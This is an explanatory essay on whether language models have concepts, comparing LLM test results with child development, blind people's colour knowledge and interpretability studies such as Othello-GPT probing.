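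Models can also have trouble with definitions themselves. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered definitions of technical terms, in some cases by removing information, and asked models whether the results were acceptable. No model caught the problem in 69 of the altered definitions. Both reasoning models accepted another 78 faulty definitions that at least one simpler model rejected. Sometimes they supplied the missing part themselves, and sometimes they noticed the problem and dismissed it. A model may therefore be able to recite a definition correctly but be bad at noticing flaws in an altered version.

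Independent evidence also suggests that models' concepts differ systematically from people's. In *The Grounding Gap*, models listed more verbal associations for abstract words than people did, and fewer feelings and inner states. Models from different companies resembled each other much more than they resembled people. These differences don't show that models misunderstand the words, but they are a reason not to assume that any misunderstandings are like people's.

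### Vocabulary and Similarities on IQ tests

The Wechsler scales are a widely used family of intelligence tests that have been given to large samples of people. They include a Vocabulary part, in which people say what words mean, and a Similarities part, in which they explain how two things, such as a kite and an aeroplane, are alike. Unlike the TOEFL items, these questions don't offer a list of answers to choose from.

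A program with a simple store of word relations did surprisingly well on the version for young children. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, used ConceptNet, a collection of statements such as "a fawn is a deer" from web users. They reduced it with singular value decomposition, the technique behind LSA, and wrote fewer than 500 lines of code to query it with the test questions. Its verbal IQ was 100, which is average, by the norms for four-year-olds and 72 by those for seven-year-olds.

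ConceptNet scored best on Vocabulary and Similarities and did badly on questions that needed common sense. On practice questions the researchers wrote, its answer to where food goes when you swallow it was the refrigerator. When the clues were that an animal lives in Africa, is a big yellowish-brown cat and has a mane if it is male, its top answer was "dog". Ohlsson and colleagues reject the conclusion that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. A child with the same total score would have scored more evenly and would not have made mistakes like these.

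Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave the adult version to ten language models. Clinical psychologists scored the answers by the usual rules and compared them with norms for people in their late twenties. The average person scores 10 on each part, about two thirds of people score between 7 and 13, and the maximum is 19. These are some of the results, along with those for Information, a test of general knowledge:

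| Model | Vocabulary | Similarities | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 14 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 19 | 8 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 14 | 19 |
| Gemini Nano | 4 | 1 | 19 |

These norms show how unusual a pattern would be in a person, which the study of the 32 concepts does not. Gemini Pro could define words as well as almost anyone, but was below average at explaining how two things are alike. Only about one person in a hundred has a Similarities score that far below their average on these three parts. One person in fifty has a gap as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, although its Similarities score was still higher than 91% of people's. About a quarter of people have a gap at least as large as GPT-4o's. So the uneven pattern was common but not universal, even among the models of 2024.

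The gap between verbal and visual scores was more extreme. Five of the six models that could read images scored below the first percentile on reasoning about pictures, and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached the tenth. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, which is part of why a ten-word vocabulary test can give some indication of general ability. Only about one person in 500 has a gap between verbal and visual scores as large as these models had.

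Newer models have narrowed this gap. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) wrote a harder set of tests and gave them to six Gemini models. Scores rose from 31% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on algebra puzzles with pictures of scales, and from 53% to 80% on finding what is missing from a picture.

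Their vocabulary test had 184 multiple-choice items, mostly on rare words such as "investiture". Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had scored at the ninth percentile on the Wechsler test when it had to write its own definitions, got 95.7% right. Choosing a definition was evidently much easier for it than writing one that a psychologist would accept. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only one item. Rare words were no harder for the models than common ones, so a tester can't make a vocabulary test harder for today's models just by choosing rarer words. Levy and colleagues had found the same pattern with word vectors, but not with students.

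### "Because they are airplanes"

A good definition has to separate what belongs to a thing from what merely tends to go with it. Text about airplanes mentions both wings and passengers, but wings are part of an airplane, while whether it has passengers depends on how people use it.

The psychologist Sandeep Prasada and colleagues call properties like wings "principled" and those like passengers "statistical". A principled property can have exceptions. For example, people think of stripes as part of being a tiger, though some tigers may lack them. Researchers have argued that nobody could learn this distinction from associations, because sentences about both kinds of property have the same form. Prasada has even questioned whether a system of associations could represent it.

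Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested this claim on language models. They first had 84 people rate 208 statements from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true), with and without a clause that gave the category as the reason:

| | Plain statement | "Because they are airplanes..." |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes have wings | 2.9 | 2.6 |
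| Airplanes have passengers | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The extra clause made little difference to the rating for wings but greatly lowered the one for passengers.

Principled properties also tend to be more common, so a model could appear to distinguish the two kinds just by tracking how common each property is. The researchers therefore asked people how likely each thing was to have each property, and controlled for their answers statistically. People's "because" ratings still separated the two kinds almost as well.

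For six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, Hu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a word and a property. "Airplane" was closer to "wings" than to "passengers", but such differences largely disappeared after adjusting for how common the properties were. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the sentences directly, as people had. After the same adjustment, GPT-3.5's ratings barely differed between the two kinds of property, while GPT-4's differed clearly. On individual items, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with people's, compared with 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and at most 0.28 for the older models.

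The comparison with the older models isn't quite fair, since cosine similarity often hides distinctions that a model can make when asked. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is better evidence, because both answered the same questions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the distinction can in principle be learned from language alone, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's training data, which could include published examples from this research or people's corrections of its answers. Still, the result counts against the claim that no system could learn the distinction from text. It also shows the value of controlling for a shortcut, since the older models would have appeared to pass if the test hadn't accounted for how common the properties are.

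### Testing the tests

Psychologists compare a test with other tests to check whether it measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their standards to language models. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

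The study of the 32 concepts gives mixed evidence of convergent validity. If classifying, generating and editing all measured how well a model understood the concepts, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was first or second on all three tasks, but DeepSeek-R1, the best of the seven models at classifying, tied with Qwen2-VL as the worst at editing. Seven models are too few to be sure, but some of the tasks probably measured other skills as well.

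Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, and found that only about half came with evidence of validity. Most of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but experts dispute nearly half of those definitions. Only 32.4% compared models with people, and only 16.0% used statistics to check whether differences between models could be due to chance. More than a quarter of the benchmarks took at least some of their questions from whatever was readily available.

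Bean and colleagues recommend measuring only the intended ability. If a task also demands a particular format or some unrelated skill, researchers should test that separately and allow for it. The generation tasks would have benefited from this, because a model that could not start a sentence with a one-syllable word when asked would fail some of them however well it understood the literary technique. A score can also be valid for a narrow claim but not a broad one. They consider GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when researchers use it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning.

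Even a valid test stops being useful for comparing models once the best ones all do equally well. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call this saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They consider it a problem for regulation because benchmarks drive important decisions about governing AI, and regulation needs stable measures. The vocabulary test is close to saturation, since the last three Gemini models all scored about 98% or more.

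Bean and colleagues reviewed only papers from leading conferences, but most people now learn about a model's scores from other sources. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), companies now establish how good their models are mainly through press releases and blog posts that highlight results on benchmarks they chose themselves.

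## People who know words without the usual experience or concept

Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who passes a well-chosen test has the concept. Work with children raises doubts about this. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1930s that a child may apply a word to exactly the right objects without having an adult's concept. By contrast, research has found that many people blind from birth draw the same inferences about colour as sighted people and explain them in the same way, although they have never seen a colour.

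### Mur, lag, bik and cev

Vygotsky did not trust definitions as a test of children's concepts, because a child may only be repeating what an adult has said. In chapter 5 of *Thinking and Speech*, Vygotsky (1934) describes a task, developed by his colleague Sakharov, that uses made-up words so that nobody could have learned the answers beforehand. More than 300 children, adolescents and adults took part.

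A later version has 22 wooden blocks in five colours and six shapes. Each has one of four nonsense words on its underside. The word depends only on the block's height and width:

| | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Tall | lag | mur |
| Flat | bik | cev |

The experimenter turns over one block, such as a triangle marked "mur", and asks the participant to pick out all the others with the same word. After each attempt, the experimenter reveals the name of another block and the participant tries again.

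Vygotsky found that the youngest children made more or less random heaps of blocks. Older children formed groups he called complexes, whose members resemble or belong with one another in various ways but follow no single rule. A child might match a yellow triangle with other blocks that have corners, notice that one of these is blue, and then add blue circles. Some complexes are based on association rather than similarity, such as a cup, saucer and spoon, which are used together. Vygotsky saw complexes in early speech too. One child said "kva" for a duck on a pond, then for any liquid, including milk, and later for a coin with an eagle on it and for other round things.

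The most advanced complex is the pseudoconcept. A child who is shown a yellow triangle picks out all the triangles and nothing else. An adult could make the same selection by forming the idea of a triangle and using it as a rule. According to Vygotsky, the child only adds blocks that look like the sample, without singling out shape as the feature that matters. He compared the pseudoconcept to a whale, which looks like a fish but is a mammal.

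Vygotsky thought that most of a preschool child's word meanings were pseudoconcepts. Adults use words consistently, so a child who copies them will end up calling the right animals "dogs", whatever method the child uses to group them. The child and the adult can then talk about dogs without either noticing a difference in what they mean by the word.

### What happens when a triangle says "lag"

A wrongly chosen block works like a control item, because turning it over distinguishes a child who is following a rule from one with a pseudoconcept. Towsey and Macdonald (2009), in *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing and Other Vygotskian Constructs*, repeated the experiment with 60 people in Johannesburg, aged 3 to 76. Suppose a participant has collected all the triangles as "mur" blocks, and one of them turns out to be labelled "lag". Someone who was following a rule will conclude that shape was the wrong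 rule and break up the whole group. A child with a pseudoconcept will remove only that triangle and insist that the rest still belong together because they are all triangles.

One five-year-old in the study insisted that two round "mur" blocks were really "cev" blocks "because they are circles", although he could already see the names of five "cev" blocks and only one of them was a circle. An eight-year-old appeared to have solved the whole puzzle, but she described one group as "big", another as "almost the same size as each other", and each of the other two as "all the same size". Her attempt to sort the blocks again showed that she had no stable rule.

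Participants also had to apply the four words to glasses and candles of different heights and widths. The eight-year-olds scored 50 points out of 80, the eleven-year-olds 45, the fifteen-year-olds 70 and the adults 60. Towsey and Macdonald warn that adults could mistake the younger children's success for a sign of a true concept, since the glasses and candles don't have the distracting colours and shapes of the blocks. They may be right, but sorting new cases is one of the things a concept is supposed to help people do. If success at it isn't evidence that a child has the concept, it is hard to see what result could show that Vygotsky was wrong about that child.

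Vygotsky also found that adolescents often sorted the blocks correctly but, when he asked them to define the word, listed the blocks in front of them. They could use the concept better than they could state it. Mancoridis and colleagues reported the reverse pattern in language models. GPT-4o, for example, stated the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to use it.

### Do children have to wait until they are twelve?

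Vygotsky thought that true concepts appear only in adolescence. Towsey and Macdonald say their results support this, because the largest rise in scores came between the ages of 11 and 15:

| Age | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 15 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 16% | 32% | 47% | 63% | 89% | 96% |

But the age gaps between the groups are not equal. The score rose by 7.9 points a year between ages 3 and 5, 5.5 between 8 and 11, and 6.3 between 11 and 15, which looks more like steady improvement than a sudden change in adolescence. Each group had only ten people, the children came from private schools, and the adults worked for a financial services company. The scores also depended partly on the researchers' judgement of how each person had reasoned.

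Later psychologists have mostly found that young children can do more than Vygotsky allowed. Rochel Gelman's *Cognitive Development* (1978) reviewed evidence that researchers had underestimated preschoolers. *Beyond Labeling* (1998), by Susan Gelman (a different psychologist), Coley and colleagues, reports that by two and a half, children are sensitive to non-obvious properties of a category and assume that its members are alike beneath the surface. For example, young children who know that a leaf-insect is an insect tend to expect its insides to be like those of other insects, whereas a child who went only by appearance would expect them to be like a leaf's. Susan Gelman's *Childhood Essentialism* (2025) calls this belief in an underlying reality essentialism, and gives "tiger", "boy" and "gold" as examples of categories that people think of this way.

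These findings count against the claim that children under twelve have no true concepts, but they don't show that the children in the block experiments were following a rule. The block task is hard for reasons that have little to do with everyday words. A participant has to combine two features, ignore two others that stand out more, and keep track of four groups at once. A child could fail at this and still have a true concept of a tiger.

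The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different objection, which Glassman (2014) summarises in a mailing list post. Fodor asked how children and adults would understand each other if children meant something different by their words. Vygotsky's chapter contains an answer. "The victor at Jena" and "the vanquished at Waterloo" differ in meaning but both refer to Napoleon. If one person knew only the first description and another knew only the second, they could talk about him for some time before either noticed the difference. Successful conversation shows that people are talking about the same things, but they may think of those things differently.

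Correct use of a word is therefore weaker evidence of a concept than it seems, even in a person, if they learned the word by copying people who already used it correctly. Language models also learn from text by people who mostly use words correctly. The block task suggests that showing the test-taker a counterexample and seeing how much of their answer they change is more informative. This test is imperfect too, because Vygotsky thought that adults often rely on pseudoconcepts in everyday life, and an adult who has never thought about what makes something a chair might also handle an awkward case by making an exception.

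### Colour words without colour

In 1690, the philosopher John Locke told a story about a blind man who believed he had finally understood the word "scarlet". The man said scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke argued that nobody can get the idea of a colour from words alone.

In *Language and Experience*, Landau and Gleitman (1985) studied how blind children learn words for seeing. One of them, Kelli, understood "look" as something she did with her hands. When the researchers told her to look up, she raised her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back. She also distinguished looking from touching. When they told her she could touch something but not look at it, she tapped it, and when they said she could look, she explored it all over. Kelli connected the word to experience, but through touch instead of sight. She had no such substitute for colour,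 but she still learned that physical objects have colours and ideas don't.

Blind adults know a good deal more. Many know that red is closer to orange than to green and that people arrange colours in a circle, according to *Consensus Paper: Current Perspectives on Abstract Concepts and Future Research Directions*. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who had been blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. They lack the relevant experience, so they presumably learned the association from language, whereas French had thought that a machine would need to experience the world as people do to get such associations right.

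Blind people's knowledge of colour may play a smaller part in how they think about objects. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when grouping them. A vocabulary test would not have shown this difference. *The Grounding Gap* found a similar difference in language models between rating properties and producing them.

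### Why two bananas match and two cars may not

Someone might know that bananas are yellow only because the words "banana" and "yellow" often appear together. Understanding why things have the colours they do takes more than knowing this association. A banana's colour comes from the way it grows, so another ripe banana will probably be the same colour. People paint stop signs red so that drivers will notice and recognise them. Cars can be almost any colour, because colour doesn't affect how they work and buyers have different tastes.

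*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people knew the colours of particular objects and whether they understood how colour relates to kinds of objects. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to answer "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about the colours of invented objects.

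The questions about invented objects matter most here because nobody can have heard what colour those objects are, so remembering which words go together isn't enough to answer. Blind and sighted participants agreed more about the causes of colour than about facts like "bananas are yellow". This is almost the opposite of what Locke would have expected, which is that blind people would pick up such facts without understanding them. A tester who asked only for the colours of familiar objects would have underestimated the blind participants' understanding.

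An earlier study from the same laboratory suggests how blind people learn about appearance. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted people to sort animals by colour, shape and skin texture, and to order them by size and height. The two groups agreed fairly well on everything but colour. They also differed in smaller ways. *Haptic Compensation* notes that both groups knew that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

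Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people work out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and how it lives. A bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, and it flies, so it is probably shaped something like a bird. This method doesn't work well for colour, because you can't infer much about whether an animal is grey or brown from the fact that it is a mammal. If blind people had learned what animals look like by memorising descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words.

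By the standard of concept possession used so far, many blind people have much of the concept of colour. They can draw inferences from it and explain why things have the colours they do. They can't tell by looking whether a new object is red, although they can ask someone. So lacking the usual experience doesn't show that a person lacks the concept. This doesn't mean that text alone would be enough, because blind people's understanding of colour also draws on handling bananas, riding in cars and knowing what it is to choose one thing over another.

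### How much colour is there in text?

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied to the animal study in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019), showing that word vectors computed from text partly matched people's judgements of how animals look. Text therefore contains some information about appearance, but this doesn't settle how blind people learn what animals look like. Animals of the same kind tend to be mentioned in similar contexts, so the vectors could reflect the same facts about kinds that Kim and colleagues think blind people reason from.

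Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared how language models represent colour words with how similar the colours look to people. The two corresponded to a significant degree, even though the models had learned only from text.

The colours of particular objects can be harder to learn this way, because people seldom state the obvious. A writer is more likely to mention that a banana is green than that it is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) compared people's answers about the colours of 521 common objects with those of language models. The models' answers were closer to how often each colour appeared with the object in text than to what people reported. Models that had also learned from images did better. Today's models would hardly ever get the colour of a banana wrong,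 but the result may help explain why blind people agree with sighted people less about facts than about causes. Blind people probably learn more from conversations about why people paint things than from the few times someone mentions the colour of a banana.

### Asking a model how a flower smells

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader comparison of four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with existing ratings from two large groups of people. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text only, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

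The ratings covered 18 dimensions of meaning. Six measured how much people experience what a word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. Five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body, such as the hands or the torso. The other seven were not directly about the senses or movement, and included how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easy it is to imagine.

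To allow for differences between people, Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with individual people with those people's agreement with one another. They counted a model as matching people on a dimension if there was no credible evidence that it agreed with them less well. With four models, that gave these results:

| Kind of dimension | Comparisons | Matches | Matches by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
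| Not sensory or motor | 28 | 16 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 | 2 of 5 |

The models did worse on the senses than on the other dimensions, and worst on movement. This pattern remained when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were. The researchers suggest that people write less about movement, or that knowledge of it depends more on having a body. But every match on a sensory or motor dimension came from GPT-4, so the gap was narrower for this model, the best of the four, than it was in the totals.

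Training on images may explain some of GPT-4's advantage. Xu and colleagues used people's ratings to measure how closely each dimension was related to sight. For example, ratings of how visual a word is had a correlation of 0.69 with ratings of how easy it is to imagine, but only 0.01 with ratings for taste. They then compared each model that had learned from images with the text-only model from the same company. Across the dimensions, the link with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

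This is only suggestive, because the models in each pair also differed in other ways. The detailed results make images look less important. These figures show how far each model's agreement with individuals fell short of people's agreement with one another, in standard deviations. A negative figure means that the model agreed with people better than they agreed with one another:

| | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text) | Gemini (text and images) |
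|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |

By this measure, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 even more for taste than for sight, though pictures can't have taught it much about taste. Gemini also learned from images but did poorly on all the senses. Xu and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, did about as well as GPT-4, and they take this as a sign that the weakness persists. But DeepSeek-V3 learned from text, not images, so its score also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without images.

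Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, also found that learning from images did not give GPT-4 a particular advantage on visual judgements. They could reconstruct the colour wheel, the same circular arrangement that many blind people know about, from the answers of GPT-4 and other GPT models. The ratings from the best model in *The Grounding Gap* came close to the human ceiling. The poor scores in Xu and colleagues' study therefore probably reflect the limits of the models of 2023 more than a permanent limit of learning from text.

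When Xu and colleagues used the original rating questions, which ask what "you" experience, a model replied that it had no body, so they asked what human beings experience instead. A good answer to the new question shows that the model knows smell is a bigger part of people's experience of flowers than of justice, but not that it knows what a flower smells like. Similarly, a blind person can know that people see rainbows.

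A poor rating doesn't prove that a model lacks a concept either, since blind people who were less likely to call a banana yellow still understood why bananas are the same colour as each other. Questions like those about the invented objects would better test a model's concept of colour. A tester could describe a new fruit and a new tool, ask which is more likely to vary in colour and why, and then reveal an exception to see what the model changes in its answer.

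## What is inside a model that passes

So far, most of the evidence about language models has come from their answers. Researchers who have a model's files can also study how it produces those answers. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers for each word into a new list, and the last layer gives the probabilities for the next word. These lists are the model's internal activity, and researchers can record or change any part of it.

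Researchers can look inside a model for a state that functions as a concept. They can compare the similarities among the model's vectors with those people see, train probes to read information from its internal activity, or change that activity and check whether the answers change as they should.

### From a description to a word

Researchers can compare a model's vectors with people's ideas only indirectly. They make one table of how similar people find each pair of things and another of how similar the model's vectors for those things are, then correlate the two. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis.

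A single word like "bat" can have several meanings, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used descriptions instead in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. (This is not the group that compared models' sensory ratings with people's.) Their prompts contained a few descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the matching word, then a new description followed only by an arrow. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both lead to "moon". The researchers took the model's vector at the last arrow, just before the model produced the word.

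The researchers mainly tested Llama 3 70B, which had learned only to predict text. Given descriptions of 1,854 everyday objects, it produced the right word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. It also did well on new descriptions written for the study, so it wasn't just recalling dictionary entries. To check whether it was copying from the prompt, they included the test description among the examples with a wrong label, such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly ignored the wrong label and gave the right word.

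They then compared the similarities among the vectors with people's judgements. One comparison used SimLex-999. Another used more than 450,000 judgements in which people picked the odd one out from pictures of three objects. The model's odd one out was the object left after pairing the two with the most similar vectors. A third test checked whether each object's vector was closer to the centre of its own category, such as animals or food, than to the centre of any other.

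| | Llama 3 70B | Word vectors | Vectors for word senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 (correlation) | 0.776 | 0.464 | 0.513 |
| Odd one out | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Category | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

The SimLex score is about as high as a single human rater's. The comparison with word vectors is a little unfair, because Llama worked from a description of each word. But the vectors for word senses also drew on a dictionary-like source, WordNet, and scored only 0.513. On the odd-one-out task, however, they came within three points of Llama. Guessing would get 33% right, and people disagree so much that no method could get more than about 68%. Llama covered a little over half of that range, and the sense vectors a little under half.

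Llama did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. Xu and colleagues compare Llama with people blind from birth, whose knowledge also differs most from sighted people's when it comes to colour.

Models whose similarities resembled Llama's also tended to do better on tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. Larger models with more training would probably do well on both, so the correlation doesn't show that the similarities caused the better scores. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may not use these vectors when it writes ordinary text.

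Even a perfect match on similarities would not show which point stands for red. If you rotated a colour wheel by half a turn, so that every colour took the place of its opposite, all the distances between colours would stay the same, and red would still be next to orange and far from green.

### Matching averages, different patterns

A model can also match people's average ratings and still group the individual items differently. Suppose people and a model rate how funny three sentences are:

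| | Sentence A | Sentence B | Sentence C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Model | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The averages are identical, but people's ratings put A with B, and the model's put A with C.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, looked for differences of this kind using 240 sentences, including idioms, jokes, sarcasm and Gen Z slang. Half were altered versions that had lost the relevant quality, so "bite the bullet" became "eat the bullet" and "This food is gas" became "The gas is food". Each of 211 students rated about 32 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic or concerning. Four models rated all 240 sentences.

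The researchers first correlated the average ratings for each type of sentence. Then they treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a vector, measured the distance between every pair of sentences, and correlated the models' distances with people's. These are the overall results with the more detailed of two prompts:

| Model | Average ratings | Distances between sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
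| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

All four models matched people's ratings better than the pattern behind those ratings, except Llama with the simpler prompt, which scored 0.31 for ratings and 0.49 for distances. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from different ways of organising meaning.

Some of the gap probably comes from the method. The distances depend on individual sentences, so they keep more of the random variation that averaging over many sentences removes. Two halves of the student group agreed with each other better than the models agreed with the students, but each half's rating of a sentence was an average over about 14 people.

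The "representations" in this study are also patterns in the ratings. The researchers didn't examine any internal activity, so the study is a more detailed test of the models' answers. It shows that agreement on averages is weak evidence of agreement on particular sentences. It doesn't show whether the models and the students arrived at their ratings in different ways.

### A board the model never saw

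It is hard to say exactly what a correct internal representation of a cup would contain. A board game is easier, because at every point there is one right answer about where the pieces are.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which a list of moves doesn't include.

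The model, Othello-GPT, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares in order, such as "D3, E3", without the rules or a board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

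The researchers then trained probes to tell from the model's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only add up weighted numbers, were wrong at least 20% of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes also work if they are trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. On black's turn a black disc is "mine", and on white's turn it is "yours". To work out a disc's colour, a probe would have to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The model already contained the information, but encoded relative to the player whose turn it was, while the researchers had first tested for colour.

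### What a probe can get wrong

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a powerful enough probe might work out the board from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues partly answered this by training the more complex probe on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. The probe was wrong at least 25% of the time, so it couldn't reliably work out the board alone. The success of linear probes makes it even less likely that the probes are working out the board themselves.

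With language, a probe can also succeed by memorising particular words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control in which researchers give each word a random label and train a second probe to predict the labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the original, the original score is little evidence that the model represents the property. A probe may also pick up something correlated with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency and part of speech. Choices like these may also help explain why two searches for opposites inside the same Llama model reached such different results.

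A probe that reads the right information doesn't show that the model uses it, because later layers may not use it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found an example in Gemma. A linear probe could detect from the model's activity whether a past gain or loss was final or only on paper, a difference that can affect how much risk people take. But when the researchers pushed the activity in the direction the probe had found, the model's risk choices didn't reliably change.

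*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of the network contribute to a probe's reading and which contribute to the model's answer. In two families of language models, the two sets didn't overlap. A probe may therefore find a concept in a part of the model that didn't contribute to the answer.

### Flipping a disc

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used its internal board by changing that board. They gave the model a list of moves, picked one square, and adjusted the model's internal activity until their probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black. The list of moves stayed the same. If the model was using the board, its predictions should then have been legal moves on the changed board.

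They had to repeat the change in several layers, because later layers look back at activity from earlier moves, which still reflects the original board, and partly undo the change. The 2023 study found a simpler method that also worked:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction for "mine"

Li and colleagues made 1,000 changes that led to boards a real game could reach and 1,000 that led to boards no legal game could produce. For each one, they counted the legal moves that the model missed and the illegal ones that it included among its top predictions:

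| | Predictions without the change | Predictions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Possible boards | 2.68 errors | 0.12 errors |
| Impossible boards | 2.59 errors | 0.06 errors |

The impossible boards are the strongest evidence. No sequence of moves in the training games could have led to them, so the model can't have learned which moves usually follow them. Its predictions for the changed boards were still almost always right.

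Interventions can also mislead, because a strong push may produce activity that never occurs in normal use. The model's reaction may then be weak evidence of how it normally works. *MetaOthello* (2026), which trained networks on several versions of the game, acknowledges that changing every layer may go too far. It also found that the directions for two versions could work about equally well for changing the board even when they were only moderately similar. So similarity between representations is an unreliable guide to what they do.

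Probing each square separately also can't show whether the model uses the same concept of "mine" across the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts. A player who understands "mine" applies the same idea to C4 and D4, but 64 separate probes could all succeed even if the model had an unrelated state for "mine" on each square.

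### Two routes to the same place

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue that legal moves and accurate probes are not enough to show that a model has a coherent picture of its world. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make legal moves more than 99% of the time.

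They propose two further tests. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If the lists lead to different boards, the model should accept some continuation after one list and reject that same continuation after the other.

Li and colleagues had also trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 championship games. Vafa and colleagues found that it failed both tests. For most pairs of openings that led to the same board, it accepted different continuations. It also failed immediately when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did well on both tests and produced nearly perfect games even with the replacements. Good players avoid most legal moves, so championship games contain far less information about what the rules allow.

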